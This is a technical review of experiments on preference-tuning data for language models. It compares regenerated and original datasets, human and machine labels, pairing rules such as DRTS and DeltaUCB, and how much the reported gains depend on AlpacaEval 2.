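To test regeneration fairly, a developer keeps a dataset's prompts, regenerates everything else, and tunes the same starting model once on the original pairs and once on the new ones. Lambert and colleagues ran this test in November 2024 with the prompts of HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref. They regenerated the data with the Tülu 3 pipeline, and DPO on the regenerated data produced better models than DPO on the originals.

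Only HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have human labels, so only on those two datasets did machine labels on new completions beat human labels on old ones. These results do not show that GPT-4o labels better than people do, because the completions changed along with the labels. No human annotators labelled the new completions, and they might have done so as well as GPT-4o or better.

Regeneration may also have changed the number of pairs. When Wang and colleagues prepared HelpSteer2 for DPO, they dropped every pair whose two answers had the same helpfulness score, which left 7,221 pairs. A pipeline that chooses from four answers and averages four ratings should drop fewer prompts because of ties. Lambert and colleagues found in a separate experiment that more unique prompts gave better models, so a regenerated HelpSteer2 could train better models just by keeping more prompts.

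The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. The team scored the models on its own evaluation suite, which it had also used to choose the judge and the final data mix. One of the suite's 12 development scores comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge.

### Comparisons that change the prompts as well

Earlier studies compared whole datasets with each other. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They concluded that synthetic data generally works best. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last column leaves out the safety category.

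| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average of six categories | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect ratings | LLM judge | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Nectar | LLM judge | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Website visitors | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
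| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

UltraFeedback comes first in both columns, but the order of the human-labelled datasets depends on whether safety is included. The 2023 Arena votes have the second-lowest average of all 14 datasets with safety included, but the highest of the human-labelled datasets without it. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the low average would reflect those volunteers and their prompts rather than human labelling in general.

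The 14 datasets also range in size from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs, and one consists entirely of maths. UltraFeedback beats HelpSteer by three points, but the cause could be its prompts, writers, labels or size, since it is six times as large. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two sets from the AlpacaFarm project, one labelled by people and one by GPT-4. The GPT-4 set came out ahead by 56.9 to 56.2, but it is twice as large. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five datasets under the same training setup, but their prompts still differ.

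### Thirty newer models on the UltraFeedback prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, from a team at ETH Zurich, has the most detailed test with fixed prompts. The team had 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Qwen3-235B, acting as judge, rated each answer on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The team calculated an expected score from the probability the judge gave to each digit from 1 to 5, rather than using the digit it would have written. For example, a 60 per cent probability of a 4 and a 40 per cent probability of a 5 give a score of 4.4. Expected scores eliminated ties, which made up 14.7 per cent of comparisons when the judge wrote whole digits.

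The answers and ratings then stayed the same while the team varied the rule for turning them into pairs:

- The UltraFeedback rule pairs the best of four randomly drawn answers with a random one of the other three.
- Best against worst takes the highest- and lowest-rated of all 30 answers.
- The fixed pair always prefers Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B and needs no judge.
- Two active methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, predict which two answers differ most and send only those to the judge.

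The starting model was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The team chose its DPO settings on the original UltraFeedback data, so any advantage from the settings would go to the original. After repeated runs, the team decided to treat differences of less than 0.8 points in the average as noise. The table shows gains over the starting model, in points out of 100.

| Pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Without AlpacaEval 2 |
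|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Two random answers | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Best against worst | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

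In the ETH experiment, models trained on the regenerated data gained 3.6 points on average when pairs were formed by the UltraFeedback rule, and models trained on the original data gained 3.7. Using newer models to write and judge the answers did not help on its own, even though some of the original answers came from models as weak as Alpaca-7B. The Olmo 3 team found the same when it modernised its pipeline. The ETH team saw a benefit from regeneration only when it also changed how it formed the pairs, and the average gain then roughly tripled.

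### How the active methods choose a pair

Best against worst needs ratings for all 30 answers to every prompt, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use a reward model's predictions and need only two ratings per prompt. The reward model has 20 small networks that each score every answer. The mean of an answer's scores is the prediction $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ measures the uncertainty, since the scores vary most for kinds of answers that were rare in the training data. Each answer has an interval from $r - \beta s$ to $r + \beta s$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the team sets to 1 or 2 (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO).

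An invented example with four answers shows how the two methods differ.

| Answer | Predicted score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could beat the other by the most. It computes $\sigma(\text{top of one interval} - \text{bottom of the other})$ for every ordered pair and picks the pair with the largest value. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, that pair also has the widest possible gap. B and D could be 3.9 points apart and A and D only 3.6, so DeltaUCB picks B and D, even though A has a higher predicted score than B.

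Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) instead draws a random score from each answer's interval and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. In this example, A has the highest score about 72 per cent of the time and B about 28 per cent, while D always has the lowest. Both methods therefore tend to select pairs with a wide quality gap, but they sometimes pick an answer whose quality is still uncertain.

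After every 64 prompts, the team retrains the small networks on the labels collected so far. Older active methods do badly at this task. Two that search for the best answers gained only 2.3 and 1.6 points on average, less than random pairing did, because they mostly paired strong answers with each other.

With either new method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat both 60,000 random pairs and the original dataset. The methods reduce only the number of labels needed, since all 30 models still have to answer each prompt. Part of that reduction comes from labels that others had collected, because the 20 networks take their input from an existing Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, which had already been trained on millions of labelled pairs.

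The results table somewhat overstates the gains from both methods. Over five random seeds, DRTS gained 11.4 points on average and DeltaUCB 10.1, compared with 12.7 and 12.0 in the table. Both still gained much more than the original data, which gained 3.5 over five seeds.

### How much depends on AlpacaEval 2

Most of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Best-against-worst pairing beats the original data by 7.4 points across all four benchmarks, but by 1.2 across the three that don't use an LLM judge. On those three, the fixed pair's lead falls from 10.0 points to 3.7, and DRTS's lead falls from 9.0 to 4.3. The UltraFeedback rule drops from a tie to 1.5 points behind the original, so under that rule, using newer models to write and judge the completions made the data worse on those three benchmarks.

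Much of the remaining advantage comes from TruthfulQA, where the methods with a wide gap raised scores by 13 to 15 points and the original data by 5.5. Averaged over GSM8K and IFEval, the gain was 5.3 points for DRTS, 5.1 for the fixed pair, 3.3 for DeltaUCB, 3.2 for the original data and 0.3 for pairing best against worst. Over five seeds, the average gain falls to 4.1 for DRTS and about 3.0 for the original data, which leaves DRTS ahead by about one point.

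AlpacaEval 2 is still useful evidence because it is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests open-ended conversation, which has no answer key, and a model that writes better replies should win more comparisons. The judge that scored the benchmark was also a different model from the one that labelled the training data. But pairing the best completion against the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 29 points and lowered the IFEval score by 1.6, which looks more like a change in style than a general improvement. The case for regenerating UltraFeedback is much stronger for a developer who wants a chat model than for one who needs a model that gets sums right and keeps to word limits, where the case is weak and depends on the pairing rule.

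Besides DPO, the team used IPO and SimPO on the UltraFeedback prompts, and these methods raise a further doubt about the AlpacaEval 2 gains. The row for the original data comes from separate runs over five seeds, which appear to use the original pairs.

| Average gain | IPO | IPO, without AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO | SimPO, without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 10.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
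| UltraFeedback rule | 13.5 | 4.1 | 18.1 | 5.3 |
| Best against worst | 15.1 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 9.8 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| DRTS | 15.8 | 6.4 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.6 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 6.4 |

Training on the original data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.0 points with DPO and by 30.4 with IPO. Switching from DPO to IPO changed the score about as much as using the best regenerated data did. A developer whose model scores poorly on AlpacaEval 2 after training on an old dataset could try a different tuning method before regenerating the answers.

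The fixed pair had the highest average with DPO, but it has the lowest of the regenerated sets with both other methods, and with IPO it falls slightly below the original. The team attributes this to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. DRTS is the most dependable regeneration recipe in this experiment. It beats the original with all three methods, whether or not the average includes AlpacaEval 2.

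### Other prompts, and reward models

The ETH team repeated the DPO experiment with the prompts from two other datasets: the Tülu 3 preference mix for the 8-billion-parameter model and an 80,000-pair Skywork collection curated for training reward models.

| Average gain with DPO | Skywork prompts | Skywork, without AlpacaEval 2 | Tülu 3 prompts | Tülu 3, without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
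| Original data | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Best against worst | 10.8 | 5.5 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 14.9 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| DRTS | 10.1 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 9.5 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

(The 7.5 for DRTS follows from its overall average, because the TruthfulQA score printed beside it does not fit that average and is probably a misprint.)

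The pattern from the UltraFeedback prompts mostly holds for the Tülu 3 prompts. The UltraFeedback rule roughly matches the original data. The rules that seek a wide gap beat the original data, but the margin shrinks without AlpacaEval 2, and most of what remains again comes from TruthfulQA. On GSM8K and IFEval together, the original Tülu 3 data gained 5.3 points, DRTS gained 5.4 and every other rule in the table gained less than 5. The original mix did especially well on IFEval, gaining 6.9. It includes almost 20,000 persona pairs in which the rejected answer breaks one specific instruction. Regeneration keeps only the prompts, so it replaces those pairs with ordinary ones.

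A dataset that works well for preference tuning can still produce a poor reward model. The next table gives the gain on RewardBench 2 for reward models trained on the same data.

| Gain on RewardBench 2 | UltraFeedback prompts | Skywork prompts | Tülu 3 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 29.5 | 37.7 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 28.7 | 23.4 | 34.3 |
| Two random answers | 27.8 | 22.3 | 36.0 |
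| Best against worst | 31.8 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 10.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 25.6 | 34.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 26.2 | 38.3 |

The fixed pair produces by far the smallest gain, about a third of the original data's. The team again cites the pair's lack of variety. The result is also consistent with the objection that a reward model can learn to recognise which of the two models wrote an answer. Being able to tell Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B would help little on RewardBench 2, which contains answers from many models.

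On the Skywork prompts, no regenerated set comes within five points of the original, which suggests that regeneration can lose the benefit of careful curation. On the Tülu 3 prompts, every regenerated set in the table except the fixed pair beats the original, even random pairs. The results on the UltraFeedback prompts are less clear. The two active methods beat the original by 1.7 and 4.4 points, but the team counts anything under two points as noise. Over five seeds, the same methods gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, slightly less than the original, though those repeats may have used settings the team chose for DPO.

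Regeneration with a fixed pair has also failed outright, for example when it replaced the judged data for OLMo 2 1B. Earlier machine pipelines produced most or all of the original data in each of these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about human labels.

### Originals with human labels

Apart from the Tülu 3 test, hardly anyone has regenerated a human-labelled dataset and compared the two versions. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this comparison for a different purpose, using prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. A model tuned on the original pairs had a win rate of 6.12 per cent, compared with 10.39 per cent for a model tuned on new answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with machine-made preferences.

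Both methods had to satisfy a formal privacy guarantee, which limits how much a tuned model can reveal about any one person's data. Developers meet such guarantees by adding noise, which may do more harm during tuning than at an earlier step. The result therefore favours regeneration for sensitive data, but the original data might have trained a much better model without the noise.

Two further projects tested relabelling by keeping the answers and replacing the human labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. They then trained small reward models on samples from each version and measured how well the models predicted held-out preferences. A model trained on 45,000 human votes did better than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels, and better than one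 trained on both samples together.

That is the clearest win for human labels in any of these tests, since there were more than twice as many machine-labeled pairs. However, the held-out preferences in this project come largely from people, which favors a model trained on human labels, and several of the researchers work for Arena, which collects the votes. The order also changed when the researchers learned a weight for each training pair, raising the weight of pairs that improved predictions on a small, trusted set. With those weights, which reduced the influence of bad machine labels, human and Gemini labels together beat human labels alone.

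*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, the second project, relabelled HH-RLHF with a probe. In the human evaluation, the probe's version won 21.7 per cent of comparisons against the original labels with DPO and a Gemma model, but 76.2 per cent with IPO and a Llama model. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen comparisons. The reversal is still too large to dismiss, but it can't be attributed to the tuning method alone because the starting model changed too.

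In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, which may matter more than equal prompts to a developer deciding whether to pay annotators. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote the conversations and two candidate replies, and Qwen3-32B chose between the replies by majority over 32 votes. A synthetic pair cost about one cent. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. They tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, and an LLM judge compared the tuned models' replies with reference answers.

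At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data matched or beat all the human datasets on helpfulness. It made most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off, and the Olmo model got worse at the highest budget. HelpSteer3, a human dataset, did little at first, but with 10,000 pairs, costing $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data never caught up with synthetic data on summarising posts. Another human dataset, of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, left all three models worse than before tuning.

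The two kinds of data use different prompts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one by Ivison and colleagues. The synthetic data may also have reached a ceiling because its completions came from one small model, a much poorer source than a pool of 30 models. Length bias in the judge does not obviously explain the early lead, because the models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter answers, averaging 82 tokens on helpfulness against 288 for HelpSteer3. The price of $1.30 looks high beside the $0.10 to $0.70 per label in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. Even at $0.50 a pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $5,000, five times the largest synthetic budget.

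## Which change brings the gain: new completions, new pairing or new labels?

Regeneration changes the completions and the labels. Keeping or changing each gives four cases. The columns show who does the labelling, rather than whether the labels are new, because new completions need new labels.

| | Original labeller | New labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Old completions | The original dataset | Relabelling: tests on UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes |
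| New completions | The original annotators or judge rate the new answers: no direct test | Regeneration: tests on HelpSteer2, MultiPref, UltraFeedback and others |

The missing case, new completions with human labels, would be the most useful because comparing it with the original dataset would isolate the effect of the completions. For HelpSteer2, this would require paying annotators to rate new answers. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' REINFORCE run, which applied human preferences to new completions but also changed the training method.

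In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, changing the pairing rule made more difference than using newer models to write the completions. Pairing is hard to separate from labelling, because a judge's ratings usually determine both which two completions form a pair and which of them is labelled as chosen.

### New labels on old completions

Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then tuned a model on each judge's labels. The models averaged 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, 57.2 with labels from Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 from GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 from GPT-4o mini and 56.6 from Llama 3.1 70B.

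A spread of 0.7 points could be chance. The team doesn't report how much DPO results vary between seeds, but it repeated supervised fine-tuning with different seeds, and the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70-billion one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats differences below 0.8 points as noise for DPO runs on the smaller model, but its average covers only four benchmarks, and an average of 12 scores should vary less.

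The test shows that several strong judges are nearly interchangeable. None of the five was a poor judge, so the result does not show that labels are unimportant, and reversed labels did harm in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. The team also did not include UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels, so the result does not show whether relabelling improves on them.

How developers prompt the judge may matter more than which judge they use. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate four responses to each prompt and changed only the rating instructions. They then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 43.5 when the judge scored each response alone from 0 to 9, and to 41.5 when the judge saw two responses side by side. The average was 40.3 when the side-by-side instructions also gave detailed criteria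 for each task and required an explanation.

This seems to contradict Arif and colleagues, whose judges agreed least with people when they scored answers alone, but agreement with people is a different measure from the labels' value for training. Three of the five benchmarks in *AIR* also use an LLM judge, and on the other two, scoring answers alone leads the plain side-by-side format by only one point. *AIR* also reports that accuracy on a benchmark for reward models is a poor guide to a labeller's usefulness. A Skywork reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama only 84.0, yet the model tuned on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher.

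### Correcting or removing doubtful pairs

Some wrong labels are plain mistakes that a developer can fix without a new judge. In 2023, Argilla noticed that some answers in UltraFeedback had the top overall score alongside a harsh critique, so it based its version of the pairs on the aspect ratings.

Most doubtful labels don't have such a simple cause. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. Some methods remove suspicious pairs, and others flip their labels. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained Llama 3 8B model's answers.

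| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flip labels that GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

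Flipping every label that GPT-4o disputes amounts to having GPT-4o relabel the dataset, and it lowered the score on all four datasets. Removing pairs by majority vote raised the score on all four, though only slightly on UltraFeedback.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither is a good choice for the preferred answer. Some of the disputed labels were correct, and flipping them introduced new errors.

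Their procedure may exaggerate the harm from flipping labels. They fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen answers before applying DPO, so a wrongly flipped label also trained the model to imitate the worse answer. In contrast, Liu and colleagues got better reward models when they swapped the labels of discarded pairs, but they used much more elaborate checks, and training a reward model involves no imitation.

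The benefit of removal shown in the table also does not hold for every model and dataset. With four other starting models, removal by majority vote raised the score for all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it for two on UltraFeedback and three on HelpSteer2. The scoring model may also share preferences with the six models that voted.

*When Data is the Algorithm* reports a larger attempt at cleaning. The researchers tuned two models on five public datasets with identical settings and scored them on 14 benchmarks, none of which uses an LLM judge. They then ran a reward model on every pair. In four of the datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of programming answers, where faults are easier to spot. A disagreement does not prove that a label is wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes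 and many HelpSteer pairs contain two answers of nearly equal quality.

The team used these scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five datasets. The first version kept a pair if the prompt was clear, the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the chosen answer's score was above a set threshold. The team restored some of the removed pairs in later versions.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
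|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO, a general-purpose mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix after filtering, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix with pairs added back, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Filtering alone gained 0.2 and 0.9 points over the Tülu 3 mix. Across all eight models tested, it gained 0.2 points on average and made two worse. But it lets developers train on 37 per cent fewer pairs for about the same result.

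Most of the full gain of 2.1 and 2.5 points came after the team added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and then 3,000 pairs for information-seeking and reasoning. The balance of tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than removing doubtful labels. The team chose the added pairs because the first version had done poorly on certain benchmarks, and it measured the improvement on the same benchmarks. The final mix still beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

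### New completions from the model in training

Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of changing the completions while keeping the prompts and pipeline the same. In one dataset, outside models wrote both answers in every pair. In a second, the Tülu model being tuned wrote one answer in every pair. A third combined both kinds of pairs so that each model appeared equally often. Including the Tülu model's own answers raised the average score compared with using only outside models.

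He et al. found a similar benefit from pairing one of the Tülu model's own answers with outside ones. For each prompt, they generated four answers with Tülu and four with outside models, and they kept the distribution of score gaps the same across datasets. The mixed pairing scored 1.4 points higher than using only outside answers and 2.6 points higher than using only Tülu's own.

In those mixed pairs, the model's own answer was sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the model's own answer was always chosen, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected, about a point below the model's score before any DPO. The proportion of the model's own answers was the same in all three datasets. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial signs of an answer's source, which is also the main objection to fixed model pairs.

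Adding more pairs from the same completions does not replace adding new prompts. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by pairing the four answers to each prompt in more ways. Training on the largest version gave about the same average score as training on the smallest, and slightly lower scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

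### Which answers to pair

When a model writes many candidates for each prompt, developers usually pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with four models and the UltraFeedback prompts. They found that going from 5 candidates to 200 brought no steady improvement and often lowered performance.

They then treated each prompt's reward scores as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. From 200 candidates they took the answers nearest to $\mu - 2s$, $\mu - s$, $\mu$, $\mu + s$ and $\mu + 2s$, along with the lowest and the highest. Seven answers give 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and tuned each of the four models on every one.

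The best chosen answer was either the highest-scoring one or the one at $\mu + 2s$, and the best rejected answer was the one at $\mu - 2s$ rather than the lowest-scoring one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs of $\mu + 2s$ and $\mu - 2s$, about three points above the usual rule. It reached 34.6 per cent when the same chosen answer was paired with one at $\mu + s$. Pairs that used the lowest-scoring answer gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which suggests that the model learned little beyond recognising extreme failures.

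Xiao and colleagues turned this into a recipe that takes the best of all the candidates as the chosen answer and the worst of five random ones as the rejected answer. With this rule, adding candidates did improve the results, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2s$, but in a normal distribution it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, whereas the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below. The recipe may therefore work mainly because it usually avoids using the lowest-scoring candidates as rejected answers.

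This is compatible with Olmo 3's rule of always rejecting the worst answer, since the worst of a handful of answers is rarely an extreme failure. But all of Xiao and colleagues' evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, and the best position for the rejected answer could differ for maths or instruction-following.

He and colleagues also found that a moderate gap between the two completions works best. Pairs two or three points apart on their scale from 0 to 9 beat pairs one point apart by 1.3 points and pairs at least four points apart by 5.4.

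### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so either the better answer or the wider gap could explain an improvement. If the gap matters most, a model can learn from two weak answers as long as one is better than the other. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and that the rejected answer has a limited role.

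They start by working out which model would minimise the DPO loss. Let $\pi_c(y)$ be the probability that the chosen answer to a prompt is $y$, and $\pi_r(y)$ the probability that the rejected answer is $y$, and assume that the two are independent. Among pairs that contain answers $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}\right).$$

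DPO's modelled probability for the same event is $\sigma(\beta[m(a) - m(b)])$, and the loss is lowest when the two agree for every pair. So $\beta\, m(y)$ must equal $\log(\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y))$ plus a constant. Solving for the tuned model gives the ideal result:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, $\pi_r$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the tuned model reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that one should not expect a model to become much better than those answers.

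But the ceiling depends on where the rejected answers came from. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 1 and every answer is excellent, fair or poor.

| Share of answers, per cent | Excellent | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Writer of the chosen answers | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| A weaker writer | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Tuned model, if it wrote the rejected answers itself | 20 | 50 | 30 |
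| Tuned model, if the weaker writer wrote them | 45 | 46 | 9 |

The chosen answers are the same in both cases, and on average they are worse than what the model already writes. The same formula predicts that the model falls to the level of the writer of the chosen answers if its own answers are the rejected ones, but rises well above both writers if the rejected answers come from a weaker writer. The second result is what the quality-gap view predicts. Real training stops long before reaching this ideal, so the figures show only the direction of the change.

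Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the model keeps writing new rejected answers as it trains. The push away from the model's own random answers averages out to almost nothing, leaving only the push towards the chosen answers, so training should resemble supervised fine-tuning on those answers. It did in their experiments. With the best UltraFeedback answers as chosen, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and fine-tuning scored 35.8, and the two were less than a point apart on four other benchmarks.

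This result is hard to reconcile with the collapse that He and colleagues saw when the same Tülu model's own answers were always the rejected ones. The collapse likely happened because their rejected answers were low-scoring ones written before training, so the model could keep reducing its loss by moving away from its old style. Rejected answers written during training change along with the model.

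For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations of these answers. The last column gives the average score on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four |
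|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from "low" to "best" adds 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from "high" to "worst" adds only 2.9. On the four benchmarks without an LLM judge, the same changes add about three and two points, respectively. The rejected answer therefore matters more than Pan and colleagues suggest, at least outside open-ended chat.

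A second experiment provides better support because it separates the quality of the chosen answers from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. When the gap was about the same, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about two points on average across MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. When the chosen answers were identical, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about 0.2 on the others.

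However, even the narrowest gap in that experiment was fairly wide, averaging 1.34 points on the reward model's scale. If the scores work as in the standard reward-model loss, that is a 79 per cent chance of preferring the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain size. At smaller gaps, the rejected answer can matter a lot. Xiao and colleagues gained 13.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 by changing only the rejected answer, from one at $\mu + s$ to one at $\mu - 2s$.

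Researchers disagree about whether it helps to improve chosen answers that are already as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit, while Pan and colleagues expect the results to keep rising. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found support for both views. They tuned Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected answer, and increasingly capable models, up to 49 billion parameters, wrote the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed as stronger models wrote the chosen answers, but scores in other sciences and coding rose steadily.

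Lee and colleagues credit the improvement outside maths to the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers. But the rejected answers came from the same source throughout, and the chosen answers improved whenever the gap widened, so the result fits Pan and colleagues' explanation equally well. Neither explanation accounts for the flat maths scores, unless the model had little left to learn in maths, as Lee and colleagues suspect.

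Lee and colleagues also tested how much of the gap comes from getting the right answer. A single model wrote all the solutions to 3,500 problems, and the team built four datasets, including one that preferred wrong solutions to right ones. All four raised the maths average, from 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. The usual preference for right over wrong did best, but the differences are small. The team infers that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning. None of the datasets had random labels, so some of the gain might come from training on such solutions regardless of which one is preferred.

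Reasoning quality was useful for selecting pairs. An LLM judge rated the solutions on five qualities, and the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one quality worked about as well as the full 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

Pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model does not guarantee a useful difference in quality. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the larger model's answer was correct in only about 66 per cent of the reasoning pairs where exactly one answer was right. With one family of search models, training a stronger model to prefer the 7-billion-parameter version's answers to the 3-billion version's lowered the stronger model's score by 1.3 points on a question-answering test.

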